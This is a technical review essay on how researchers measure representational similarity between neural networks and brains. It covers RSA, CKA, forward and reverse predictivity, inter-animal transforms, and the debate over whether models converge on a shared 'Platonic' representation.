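Both networks always give the correct answer, yet RSA between them is −1 with squared distances, CKA is 0.20, and linear predictivity, pooled over both units, is 0.33 in each direction. The subtracting network's layer represents a green circle and a red square identically, and the adding network's layer represents a red circle and a green square identically. No mapping from either layer, however complex, can recover the distinction that layer has lost.

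Lampinen and colleagues argue in their follow-up that researchers who base a noise ceiling on differences between subjects treat those differences as noise. Some of the differences may instead be a real part of the computation that each brain represents in its own way. In their simulations, networks that had learned several easy features matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched each other, although the easy-feature networks could not do the hard tasks. A model could therefore reach the ceiling without being able to do what the brain area does.

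A different metric would not necessarily solve the problem. A metric that ignored variance would give as much weight to noise as to weak but important signals. In extreme cases, ordinary decoding may be unable to find the features a system uses. Homomorphic encryption, for instance, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so each intermediate state looks meaningless to anyone without the key. Such calculations are generally too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such constraints push learning systems towards simpler formats. They still consider representational analysis useful because the strong features it finds do affect behaviour, but they object to assuming that it has found all the important ones.

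One way to judge a low similarity score is to measure how much networks with the same solution differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They made 100 network versions of each program, with varied weights and architectures, and tested whether a network's representations were closer to those of another version of the same program than to those of a different program. On their scale, 1 means similarity cannot separate versions of the two programs and 0 means it always can. The average was 0.43 for pairs of sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs of a sorting and a counting program.

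If a comparison's score falls within the range for versions of one program, a low raw score is poor evidence of a difference. Nobody can make 100 versions of a brain that are known to share a solution. Recordings from other animals of the same species are the nearest substitute, though the animals could differ in the way Lampinen and colleagues describe.

### What can be read out

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, state precisely how the two kinds of similarity are related. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X, and let Y be the correct output. The representations are *functionally similar* for that task if

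I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

which means that once we know either representation, the other adds no information about the output. They are *representationally similar* if the same holds with X in place of Y.

Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task whose output Y depends only on the input X. If one representation adds no information about the input beyond what the other carries, it cannot add any about an output that the input determines. Functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity, because two representations can agree on the output while keeping different information about the input. For example, the subtracting and adding networks each determine the correct output, but they confuse different pairs of pictures.

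These definitions allow readouts of any complexity. Usable information counts only what a chosen family of readouts, such as linear ones, can extract. The guarantee still holds if applying one allowed mapping after another always gives an allowed mapping, as it does for linear maps. The choice of family can change whether two representations count as equivalent. The two hidden layers in our 2 × 2 example are equivalent if we allow all linear maps, but not if we allow only rotations.

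Almudévar and Ortega tested the relationship between representational and functional similarity in 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks. They measured representational similarity by how well each layer could reconstruct the other, taking the worse of the two directions. To measure functional similarity, they fed one layer's activity through a fitted map into the rest of the other network and checked how much accuracy remained. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy in both directions. But many pairs with low representational similarity also had high functional similarity. The networks were all trained with labels, and the researchers compared only layers from similar architectures, so the results may not extend to language models or brains.

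The guarantee holds only when similarity is complete. If a hard feature explains 5% of the variance, a mapping could reconstruct the other 95% and lose that feature entirely.

A related result helps explain why two systems can share a function and still have low CKA. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that linear CKA equals the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts from two systems, over a wide range of random tasks and with a penalty on large weights. This average can be low even if the readouts agree on the one task both systems perform. For the subtracting and adding networks, the best readouts of the correct output are identical, although CKA is only 0.20.

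The guarantee is consistent with the planted-pixel studies, in which networks using different features had nearly the same geometry, because function in this framework means what a readout can recover from the representation on the inputs tested. On photographs with the planted pixels, both the normal network and the pixel network carried the information needed to name the category. They derived it from different features, but the definitions do not depend on which features a network uses. Without the pixels, the geometries no longer match, so the guarantee does not apply.

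Internal organisation can also differ when the inputs have no planted feature. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks on MNIST and gave some an extra objective that made hidden units specialise in single digits. Both versions were about 98.5% accurate. With 20 random starts of each version, RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores were all at least 0.94 and did not differ significantly. But a measure of how the units' response profiles were arranged fell from 0.96 to 0.50.

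The specialised networks were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28% compared with 32%), so the two versions were not functionally identical on every input. Bertram and colleagues did not try one-to-one matching, which might have detected the specialisation.

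## Predicting the brain from a model, and the model from the brain

Most claims that a vision network resembles the primate visual system rely on linear predictivity. A good fit means that some weighted sum of the network's features reproduces a neuron's responses to new images. The network may contain many other features that the brain lacks, and in some datasets a good fit mainly reflects properties of the stimuli or the recordings.

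### Ten years near one half

*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), published the same year as Yamins and colleagues' IT study, set out a procedure that later work largely kept. The researchers fitted a ridge regression from each model to each IT site on 80% of the data, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this for ten random splits. To correct for noise, they split the repeated presentations of each image into two halves and correlated the halves' average responses. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full average is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.6 implies a reliability of 0.75. Explained variance is then divided by this reliability, so a model that explains 37.5% of the raw variance gets a corrected score of 50%.

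Brain-Score turned this procedure into a benchmark for ranking networks. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) defines the overall score as the mean of four parts. Two are linear predictivity for 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, recorded while monkeys viewed 2,560 images of single objects pasted on random backgrounds. The third compares the network's choices with those of people, image by image, and the fourth concerns how long IT takes to resolve an object's category. A network that gains 0.04 on behaviour alone therefore rises by 0.01 overall, even though it predicts IT no better than before.

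Models predict IT responses little better now than they did in 2014, when the network that Yamins and colleagues tested explained 48.5% of the variance. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, puts the figure at about half and notes that vision scores have stayed at similar levels for ten years.

Better object recognition no longer makes networks better models of the brain either. Mineault cites *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), which found that among networks that name more than about 70% of test photographs correctly, the more accurate ones explain less of the variance in high-level visual neurons and agree less with human judgements. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, varied network size and training-set size and found,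 by Mineault's account, that the match to neurons levels off with more data while the match to behaviour keeps improving. These apparently conflicting results on behaviour could both be true, because accuracy and training-set size are different variables, and one can increase without much change in the other.

These findings weaken an argument that made the 2014 result persuasive. Yamins and colleagues selected their network for accuracy alone, and it still predicted IT well, which suggested that the demands of the task had shaped both the network and IT. If task demands alone explained the match, the most accurate networks should predict IT best.

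The unexplained half of the variance may not all come from differences between networks and brains, though. Dividing by the reliability corrects for noise in the neurons' responses, but not for regression errors caused by too few training images.

### Dimensions and the number of images

Suppose a neuron's response is exactly a weighted sum of a network's units, with no noise. The network's activity varies equally along d independent directions, and the regression has n training images, where n is less than d. The images determine the weights along only n directions, and a regression with a very small penalty sets the weights along the others to about zero. On average, those n directions contain a share n/d of the squared length of the true weight vector, so the expected score on new images is

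R² = n / d.

With 2,000 training images, a network that varies along 10,000 directions scores 0.20, even though it contains everything needed to predict the neuron. A second network that carries the same signal but varies along only 1,000 directions scores 1.

Ridge regression also favours the directions along which the network's activity varies most, so the score depends on how the network's variance is divided among its principal components (its spectrum) as well as on which features it has. Two networks with the same information can get different scores because one carries the neuron's signal on larger components.

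Extra dimensions can also *raise* the score. A network with more independent features is more likely to include the ones that a given neuron responds to, and the regression can give the rest little or no weight. With enough images, a large and varied set of features will predict many neurons well, however the network produced them. This is one reason networks with very different designs can fit IT about equally well. Similar scores may hide real differences. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict neurons equally well until researchers used them to design images that control neural firing.

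Tests on artificial systems, where the right answer is known, show what can be inferred from a score. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, generated 1,500 stimuli from five independent factors: horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and colour. A simulated brain of 32 units encoded all five. One model kept only the two position factors, another kept only the other three, and a third kept all five.

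| Model | Model predicts brain (r) | Brain predicts model (r) | RSA | Top CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five factors | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Position only | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Size, orientation and colour only | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The two partial models share no factors, yet both look moderately similar to the brain, and their scores don't show which factors each one lacks. The forward score mainly reflects how many of the five factors a model kept. Likewise, if a real network predicts half the variance in IT, the unexplained half could involve almost anything.

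Kamitani's alternative is to test one kind of change at a time. The method takes two stimuli that differ in a single factor, translates the resulting change in brain activity into the model's units, and compares it with the model's own change. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement, the position model's error was 0.02 for changes in position and about 0.57 for the other factors, roughly the same as for a model with no factor structure. The other partial model showed the reverse pattern. When the method was applied to fMRI from five people and three vision networks, agreement was closest for whether an object was animate. Like stimuli designed to separate features, the method tests only changes that the researcher has thought to name.

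### Shortcuts in language data

Language models produced even more impressive fits than vision networks. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, predicted brain responses to a set of sentences nearly as well as any model could. A 2024 reanalysis of the same datasets attributed much of this success to how the researchers had split the data and to the similarity between consecutive brain measurements.

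Suppose half the variance in a voxel is a slow drift that stays nearly constant within each passage of text, and the sentences have no effect. If researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, almost every test sentence has neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Sentences in a passage also share a topic and vocabulary, so a language model's features identify the passage. The regression can then learn the drift for each passage and reach an R² of about 0.5 without predicting any response to language. If the researchers hold out whole passages instead, the score falls to 0. A model's score can also rise because its features track a sentence's length or its position in the passage, if brain activity varies with either.

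Even after a proper split, a good fit may come mostly from vocabulary. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, used fMRI responses to 627 English sentences. They kept the brain data the same but altered the network's input by changing the word order, deleting words, or substituting other sentences. The match depended mainly on the meanings of the words and much less on the syntax. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, cite related results, including high scores from untrained transformers. They also cite a better-controlled analysis in which the average meanings of single words, together with word rate, accounted for most of what transformers could explain.

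### Who did what to whom

Fodor and colleagues designed 108 sentences to separate vocabulary from structure. The sentences came in six sets of 18, and each set varied a base sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some versions added details, which kept most of the meaning but reduced the overlap in words. Others swapped the nouns, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which keeps the words but changes who did what. Thirty people read every sentence four times in a high-resolution fMRI scanner.

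The researchers used RSA to compare these data with four kinds of model. The first averaged the vectors of the words in a sentence and so ignored word order. The second was a group of five transformers. The third represented each sentence as a graph of concepts and relations, and the fourth kept separate word vectors for each role, such as the agent or the recipient of an action.

Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, transformers matched activity in the brain's language areas no better than the word averages did (a difference of 0.001, p = 0.50). Most of these pairs come from different sets and share few words, so vocabulary is enough to tell them apart. The results were different for the 918 pairs from the same set.

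| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of concepts | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors separated by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative values follow from the design. Within a set, the pairs with the most words in common often differ in meaning, so a model that relies on vocabulary assigns high similarity to sentences that evoke relatively dissimilar brain responses. The transformers did much better than the word averages, but their similarity scores still tended to reflect shared vocabulary. Of the transformers and word-vector models tested, only DefSent did not have a negative correlation.

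This is a good demonstration of the modulation effect on real data, since two kinds of model that were indistinguishable on ordinary pairs differed on controlled ones. The implications for transformers are less clear. People's similarity ratings were very reliable, but their correlation with the brain data on these pairs was almost zero, which Fodor and colleagues call surprising. If the readers' explicit sense of meaning does not match the geometry of their brain activity, a transformer's failure to match that geometry is weak evidence that it misrepresents meaning. The best correlation was also very small, at 0.070.

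As Fodor and colleagues stress, the results also don't show that transformers lack information about roles. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, a higher correlation than any model in the table achieved. The role-based model also got its roles from GPT-4, itself a transformer, which labeled the words. More likely, transformers encode roles in directions that carry little variance and so barely affect a score based on distances between whole sentence vectors. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern for hard features in small networks. If transformers do encode roles this way, they differ from the brain in how strongly they represent sentence structure, and a regression that could give extra weight to the role directions might find a better match.

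### Predicting the network from the brain

Forward predictivity cannot detect features that a network has and the brain lacks, because the regression gives them no weight. Muzellec and Kar (2026), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore also ran the regression in reverse, using neurons in macaque IT to predict each unit of a network. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the stimuli were 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and faces, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

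Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in IT often contained units that IT activity could not predict, but predictions between monkeys were about equally good in both directions. Muzellec and Kar take this symmetry as confirmation that the networks represent things that IT does not.

Symmetry alone does not establish that, because experimenters record a small sample of the neurons in IT but can use every unit in a network. Suppose a network and the IT cortex of every monkey have exactly the same 300 equally variable dimensions, and each neuron or unit responds to a random mixture of them. If researchers record 200 neurons per monkey, with no noise and plenty of images, each monkey's recorded neurons cover only 200 of the 300 dimensions.

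| Prediction | Expected R² |
|---|---|
| Network to monkey | 1 |
| Monkey to network | 0.67 |
| Monkey to monkey, either way | 0.67 |

In this example, the forward score exceeds the reverse score and the monkeys predict each other symmetrically, even though no mismatch exists. Comparing the monkey-to-network score with the monkey-to-monkey score is more informative, because a real mismatch would make the first lower than the second when both use the same number of recorded neurons. The example also shows why monkey-to-monkey predictivity, which the documentation for the *reverse_pred* software calls a "biological upper bound", does not limit the forward score of a network with many more units.

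Differences between units support Muzellec and Kar's interpretation more directly. IT predicted some units in their data well and others hardly at all, whereas in the example it would predict every unit about equally well. They call the well-predicted units "common" and the others "unique". In Muzellec and Kar (2025), *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, the best-predicted units were also better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how accurately people and macaques tell objects apart, across object categories. Similarly, the IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted best were the better guide to human behaviour. The features that brains and networks share thus seem to matter most for recognising objects, at least in primates.

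It is less clear what the unique units respond to. Mineault suggests that many of them carry brittle features, which help a network classify its training images but do not generalise well. He cites Muzellec and Kar's finding that networks have higher reverse predictivity after adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes and so should make brittle features less useful. Kar, quoted by York University, infers that current networks owe some of their success at vision to "internal strategies that the brain may not use". The regressions do not establish this, because a unit that IT cannot predict may have little effect on the network's answers. Testing whether it does would require removing the unit.

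Modelling choices that raise the forward score can lower the reverse score. The abstract of Muzellec's talk *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* gives larger networks and training for a single task as examples, and reports that training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives improved both scores. If networks have grown partly by adding features that the brain lacks, a benchmark that uses only the forward score would not penalise them.

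Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, changed a network's spectrum to see how the two scores would respond. Their network learned without labels, by matching differently altered versions of the same photograph. If the variance of its ith principal component falls off as

λᵢ ∝ i^(−α),

a larger α concentrates the variance in fewer directions. Over 100 components, for example, α = 0.5 gives 67 effective dimensions and α = 1.5 gives about 5. The researchers added a penalty that pushed α in one layer towards a chosen value during training, and then compared that layer with recordings from 168 IT sites. In the networks with the highest α, reverse predictivity was 29%, compared with 12% without the penalty.

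Kostousov and colleagues combined forward predictivity (F) and reverse predictivity (R) in a harmonic mean, 2FR/(F + R), which rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the drop in forward predictivity as modest, but these averages imply a drop from between 50% and 60% to about 33%.

The experiment confirms that the spectrum affects both scores, but reverse predictivity may have risen only because a network with fewer effective dimensions is easier to predict from any fixed number of neurons. In the example above, cutting the network from 300 dimensions to 200 could raise the reverse score from 0.67 to 1 without adding anything brain-like. Comparing the result with how well the same neurons predict an unrelated network with an equally steep spectrum would help to distinguish this effect from a real increase in similarity to the brain.

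### Using the mapping between animals

Reverse prediction still leaves open what kind of mapping to use. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, by Thobani, Yamins and colleagues, takes the mapping from comparisons between animals. Drawing on philosophical work on mechanistic models, it defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps one animal's responses in a brain area onto another's as accurately as possible. Researchers then use the same functions to map between a model and an animal in both directions. A model passes if it maps to and from the animals as well as they map to and from each other.

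The researchers first tried this on simulated animals, which were copies of a network model of mouse visual cortex trained from different random starting weights and with the training data in different orders. Although the copies had the same design and task, linear regression predicted one copy's units from another's only moderately well in the middle layers. The reason was the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its output. The model used the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which compresses negative inputs towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged.

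This can hide a simple relationship. For example, suppose a unit in one copy has summed inputs of −2, 0 and 2 for three images, and a unit in the other copy has 2, 0 and −2. Changing the sign of one set of inputs gives the other exactly. After softplus, the outputs are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 in one copy and 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 in the other, and a linear fit between them explains only 78% of the variance.

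In the simulations, the copies' summed inputs were close to linearly related at every layer. The activation function pulled the copies apart, and the next layer's weighted sums brought them back together. Thobani and colleagues therefore built a mapping with three steps:

1. Invert the activation function to recover the first copy's summed inputs.
2. Apply a fitted linear map to predict the second copy's summed inputs.
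3. Apply the activation function to obtain the second copy's outputs.

This mapping was considerably more accurate than linear regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million images for the same task was not substantially better, which suggests that the three steps capture most of what can be predicted about one copy from another.

The researchers also measured how well each mapping distinguished between layers. For a given layer in a given copy, let a be its average dissimilarity to the same layer in the other copies, and b its average dissimilarity to all other layers. Their score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is near 1 if corresponding layers match closely and different layers do not. For example, it is 0.75 when a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. The three-step mapping scored higher than linear regression. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, scored lower because it found too little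 similarity between corresponding layers in different copies. The seven-layer network was too flexible and made different layers look more alike. The best method did well at both identifying mechanisms and prediction, although stricter methods are often assumed to be better at the first and worse at the second.

Recordings from 31 mice gave a similar ranking. A version of the mapping that only approximates the activation function predicted recordings from other animals better than linear regression did, and soft matching was again the least accurate. In human fMRI data, ridge regression did about as well as the three-step mapping. Thobani and colleagues suggest that fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the activation function. If so, the right mapping depends on the recording method as well as the species.

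The two-way comparison also distinguished models that forward regression could not. One was a topographic network, whose units are arranged on a simulated sheet of cortex and trained to respond like their neighbours. It predicted human brain activity about as well as networks without this constraint, but its units were much easier to predict from brain activity than theirs when the constraint was of intermediate strength. Earlier work had favoured the same network because it reproduced how responses are laid out across the cortex.

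That agreement with independent evidence is encouraging. But a constraint that makes neighbouring units respond alike probably also reduces the network's effective dimensionality, making its responses easier to predict from any brain. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that recording only some of the neurons may affect brain-to-model prediction, and plan to investigate this.

They also describe their results as showing "high specificity in mechanism identification". They measured whether a mapping can distinguish one brain area or network layer from another. Areas such as V1 and V4 respond very differently to the same images, so separating them is much easier than separating two mechanisms that respond alike. If a model relied on texture and a brain area on shape, and texture and shape were correlated in the test images, the inter-animal mapping could still predict each set of responses from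 the other. The approach gives a principled way to choose the mapping and a realistic standard for a good score, but it still needs stimuli in which such features vary independently.

### Does prediction explain?

The dispute over the value of these scores has become more urgent because some researchers now train networks directly on brain recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of this kind, and Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building one in 2026. In November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body.

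A foundation model's fit cannot provide the kind of evidence that linear predictivity provided in 2014. The 2014 network was not trained on neural recordings, so its success suggested something about what shapes IT. A network trained on recordings is optimized to predict neurons, so its success mainly indicates that the recordings contained enough information to learn from.

A model's size can also make it hard to understand. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that Newton's laws can be simplified to explain why someone on a swivel chair spins faster after pulling in their arms and legs. A model with a huge number of parameters may have no such short description. This is a limit on human understanding more than on the model. Researchers may still find simpler rules by experimenting on a network that predicts the brain well, which is far faster than experimenting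 on an animal.

*Trading places*, published in The Transmitter, makes the stronger objection that explaining a mechanism requires measuring and manipulating its parts to learn which predictive relations survive which interventions. For example, a model of the weighing coin sorter could learn to use each coin's diameter to predict how far the pan sinks. It would do well on ordinary coins, and collecting millions more of them would not reveal the mistake. Sticking putty on a cent would reveal it, because the putty adds weight without changing the diameter.

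Mineault treats similarity between capable networks and brains as the default, though he does not claim that networks will simply converge on the brain. He therefore finds the places where they diverge the most interesting to study. His examples include the plateau in IT and the units that IT cannot predict. On this view, a high score is a reason to look for stimuli on which the model fails, because those failures may point to constraints that brains have and networks lack. This is a more productive use of predictivity than ranking models by it, although researchers must still trace each divergence to a particular part of the brain or the network.

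## Whether models converge on one representation

Mineault treats similarity between brains and capable networks as the default because of an influential idea about what networks learn in training. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training objective, data and modality (the kind of input they receive, such as images or text). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows of events in the world.

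The hypothesis is that representations become more alike as models become larger and more capable, and that they converge on a representation of how likely events in the world are to occur together. Evidence for the first claim is not necessarily evidence for the second, because models could also converge on shared errors.

Huh and colleagues define similarity through the kernel, the table of inner products between a model's activity patterns for every pair of inputs. Two models with the same kernel have the same geometry, even if they produce it through different steps.

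### Images and their captions

Most language models in the study could not take photographs as input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. Here mKNN measures how many of a picture's 10 nearest neighbours have captions among the 10 nearest neighbours of its own caption. The researchers calculated it for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

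Language models that predicted text better had higher alignment scores with vision models, and better vision models had higher scores with language models. The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of 10, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

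They also compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to each other. But most of the models were small networks that differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. Competence therefore varied with training data, and either could explain the greater similarity.

The choice of mKNN matters because Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA, even between models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. This is reasonable, but agreement about neighbours is a weaker result than agreement about the whole kernel.

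### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs might be able to rely on ear shape alone, but one that also has to name breeds and judge distances needs much more information.

This limits what a representation must contain but doesn't determine its geometry, because a linear readout can undo any invertible linear change Q to the activity, however many tasks there are.

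Another proposed cause of convergence is capacity. If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to get close to it because they can search a wider range of representations. But this argument works only if the best representation is unique, and Q again shows that many representations can be equally good.

The remaining cause is a bias towards simple solutions, which Huh and colleagues expect to be stronger in larger networks. This bias could determine which of several equally good representations a network learns. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, minimising a norm did select a unique geometry, but the geometry depended on which norm was minimised. Two models therefore also need to have the same kind of simplicity bias to converge.

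### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the vision-language comparison with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 image-text pairs from the same collection. They calibrated the scores against shuffled pairings, then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability ranking.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
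| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

More capable language models also tend to be wider and deeper, which inflates raw CKA and Procrustes scores but hardly affects mKNN.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence largely disappears. The remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 could reflect a weak trend, but they no longer support the strong one in the raw scores. Results were similar for videos and their descriptions, where mKNN rose clearly for the larger video models but calibrated CKA showed no trend.

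They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker "Aristotelian" one, that models converge on which stimuli are neighbours. It is weaker because identical kernels would guarantee identical neighbours, but not the reverse. Distances did not match across models even for nearby stimuli, since a version of CKA that responds mainly to close pairs showed no alignment after calibration.

### Neighbours without distances

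In September 2026, You and colleagues objected that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once, because mKNN is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To find out which difference mattered, they needed a global score that ignores distances.

They used minimum spanning trees. To build one, start with all the stimuli unconnected and go through the pairs from closest to farthest. Link a pair only if no chain of earlier links already connects its members. The finished tree connects all n stimuli with n − 1 links and has the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that the two systems' trees, T_X and T_Y, have in common:

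spanning-tree overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

If the stimuli are paired at random, the expected overlap is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 stimuli.

Five points on a line are enough to show how two systems can agree on neighbours and links but not on distances. Suppose each system has one unit, with these responses to five stimuli:

| System | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 27 |
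| Y | 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 27 |

In both systems, a's two nearest neighbours are b and c, b's are c and d, c's are b and d, d's are b and c, and e's are c and d. Both spanning trees consist of the links a–b, b–c, c–d and d–e. So with k = 2, mKNN and the spanning-tree overlap are both 1.

Yet the overall arrangements are very different. Stimulus a is far from the other four in X, while stimulus e is the isolated one in Y. The ten pairwise distances correlate at only 0.17, and CKA is 0.43.

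You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight if its length differed between the two systems. In our example, a–b is 20 units long in X and 4 in Y, and d–e is 4 in X and 20 in Y. With their most tolerant setting, τ = 1, a fivefold mismatch reduces a link's weight to one fifth. The tree score falls from 1 to (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.6.

In the real models, both distance-free scores were above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. The table shows how much of each calibrated score remained, on average, when distances also had to agree.

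| Tolerance for distance mismatch (τ) | mKNN remaining | Spanning-tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A smaller τ penalises any given mismatch more heavily, which explains some of the decline. The rise with model size also flattened at both the local and the global scale, which is more informative. The same happened with video and text, and when the researchers replaced straight-line distance with one adapted to the local shape of the data. This is good evidence that the models agree much more about which stimuli belong together than about how far apart they are.

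The evidence for *global* agreement is weaker, because a spanning tree always contains the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbour, and these local links make up at least half of the tree's links. This helps explain why the two distance-free scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. A more demanding test would count only the links that join separate clusters.

### Neighbours among thousands and among millions

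In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two cars, each will be the other's nearest neighbour in both a vision model and a language model, even if one model groups cars by pose and the other by make. With thousands of cars, the nearest neighbours can differ between the models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by searching for neighbours of the same 1,024 queries in much larger collections. With k = 10, the mKNN between a vision model and a language model was 0.135 in the original collection and 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but it means fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Pairs of models with the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more candidates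 does not fully explain the drop.

When k, the number of neighbours compared, was 1% of the collection, the vision-language score stayed stable as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is really about broad categories, meaning that models place a car near other cars but differ on which one is closest. In a collection of a million, the trend for stronger language models to align better with vision also disappeared when k was 10, but returned when k was 1% of the collection.

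Newer language models don't clearly continue the original trend either, and whether they appear to depends on how researchers measure capability. When Koepke and colleagues used reasoning and knowledge tests, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. When they used the original study's text-prediction and common-sense benchmarks, the trend partly continued.

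Longer captions reduced the difference between modalities but did not remove it. On a set of labelled photographs, the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words per caption. CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the level found between vision models, whereas RSA reached only 51–58%. RSA was highest when the researchers kept only the three largest principal components, which suggests that the similarity mostly reflects a few broad distinctions.

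However, the mismatch extends beyond fine detail. For images within a single class, RSA reached 77–85% of the level between vision models, a higher proportion than for all images together. It is therefore too simple to say that the models share coarse structure but not fine structure.

### A small shared core

Comparisons of whole representations can't show what the models share. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, therefore examined more than 200,000 principal components from vision networks one at a time. They used regressions from other networks to predict each component's values for held-out images, and defined the component's universality as the median correlation between the predicted and actual values. They also measured how well fMRI responses from eight people predicted each component.

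Networks differed in their random starting weights in one group, their architectures in another and their training tasks in a third. In every group, most components scored near 0 on both universality and similarity to the brain, while a small number scored high on both. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.61 to 0.68. Components with high variance tend to be more universal, but the correlations were still 0.29 to 0.40 after controlling for variance rank.

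Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions. RSA with the visual cortex barely changed, and in the trained networks it rose slightly. A model can therefore lose almost everything that distinguishes it from other models and still keep its RSA score with the brain.

Fewer dimensions may be model-specific than the low universality scores suggest. The regressions used only 872 images, and the predicting networks had many more units than that, so some low-variance components may be shared but too hard to predict from so few images.

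Mineault explains how a small shared core can coexist with many model-specific dimensions: measures that weight dimensions by variance barely register the low-variance ones. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions. They share ten, each with variance 10, and the other 990 are unrelated and have variance 0.1 each. With unlimited stimuli,

CKA = (10 × 10²) / (10 × 10² + 990 × 0.1²) = 0.99.

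The networks score almost perfectly even though 99% of their dimensions, carrying about half of their variance, have nothing in common. Procrustes, which does not square the variances, gives 0.50 after scaling to norm 1.

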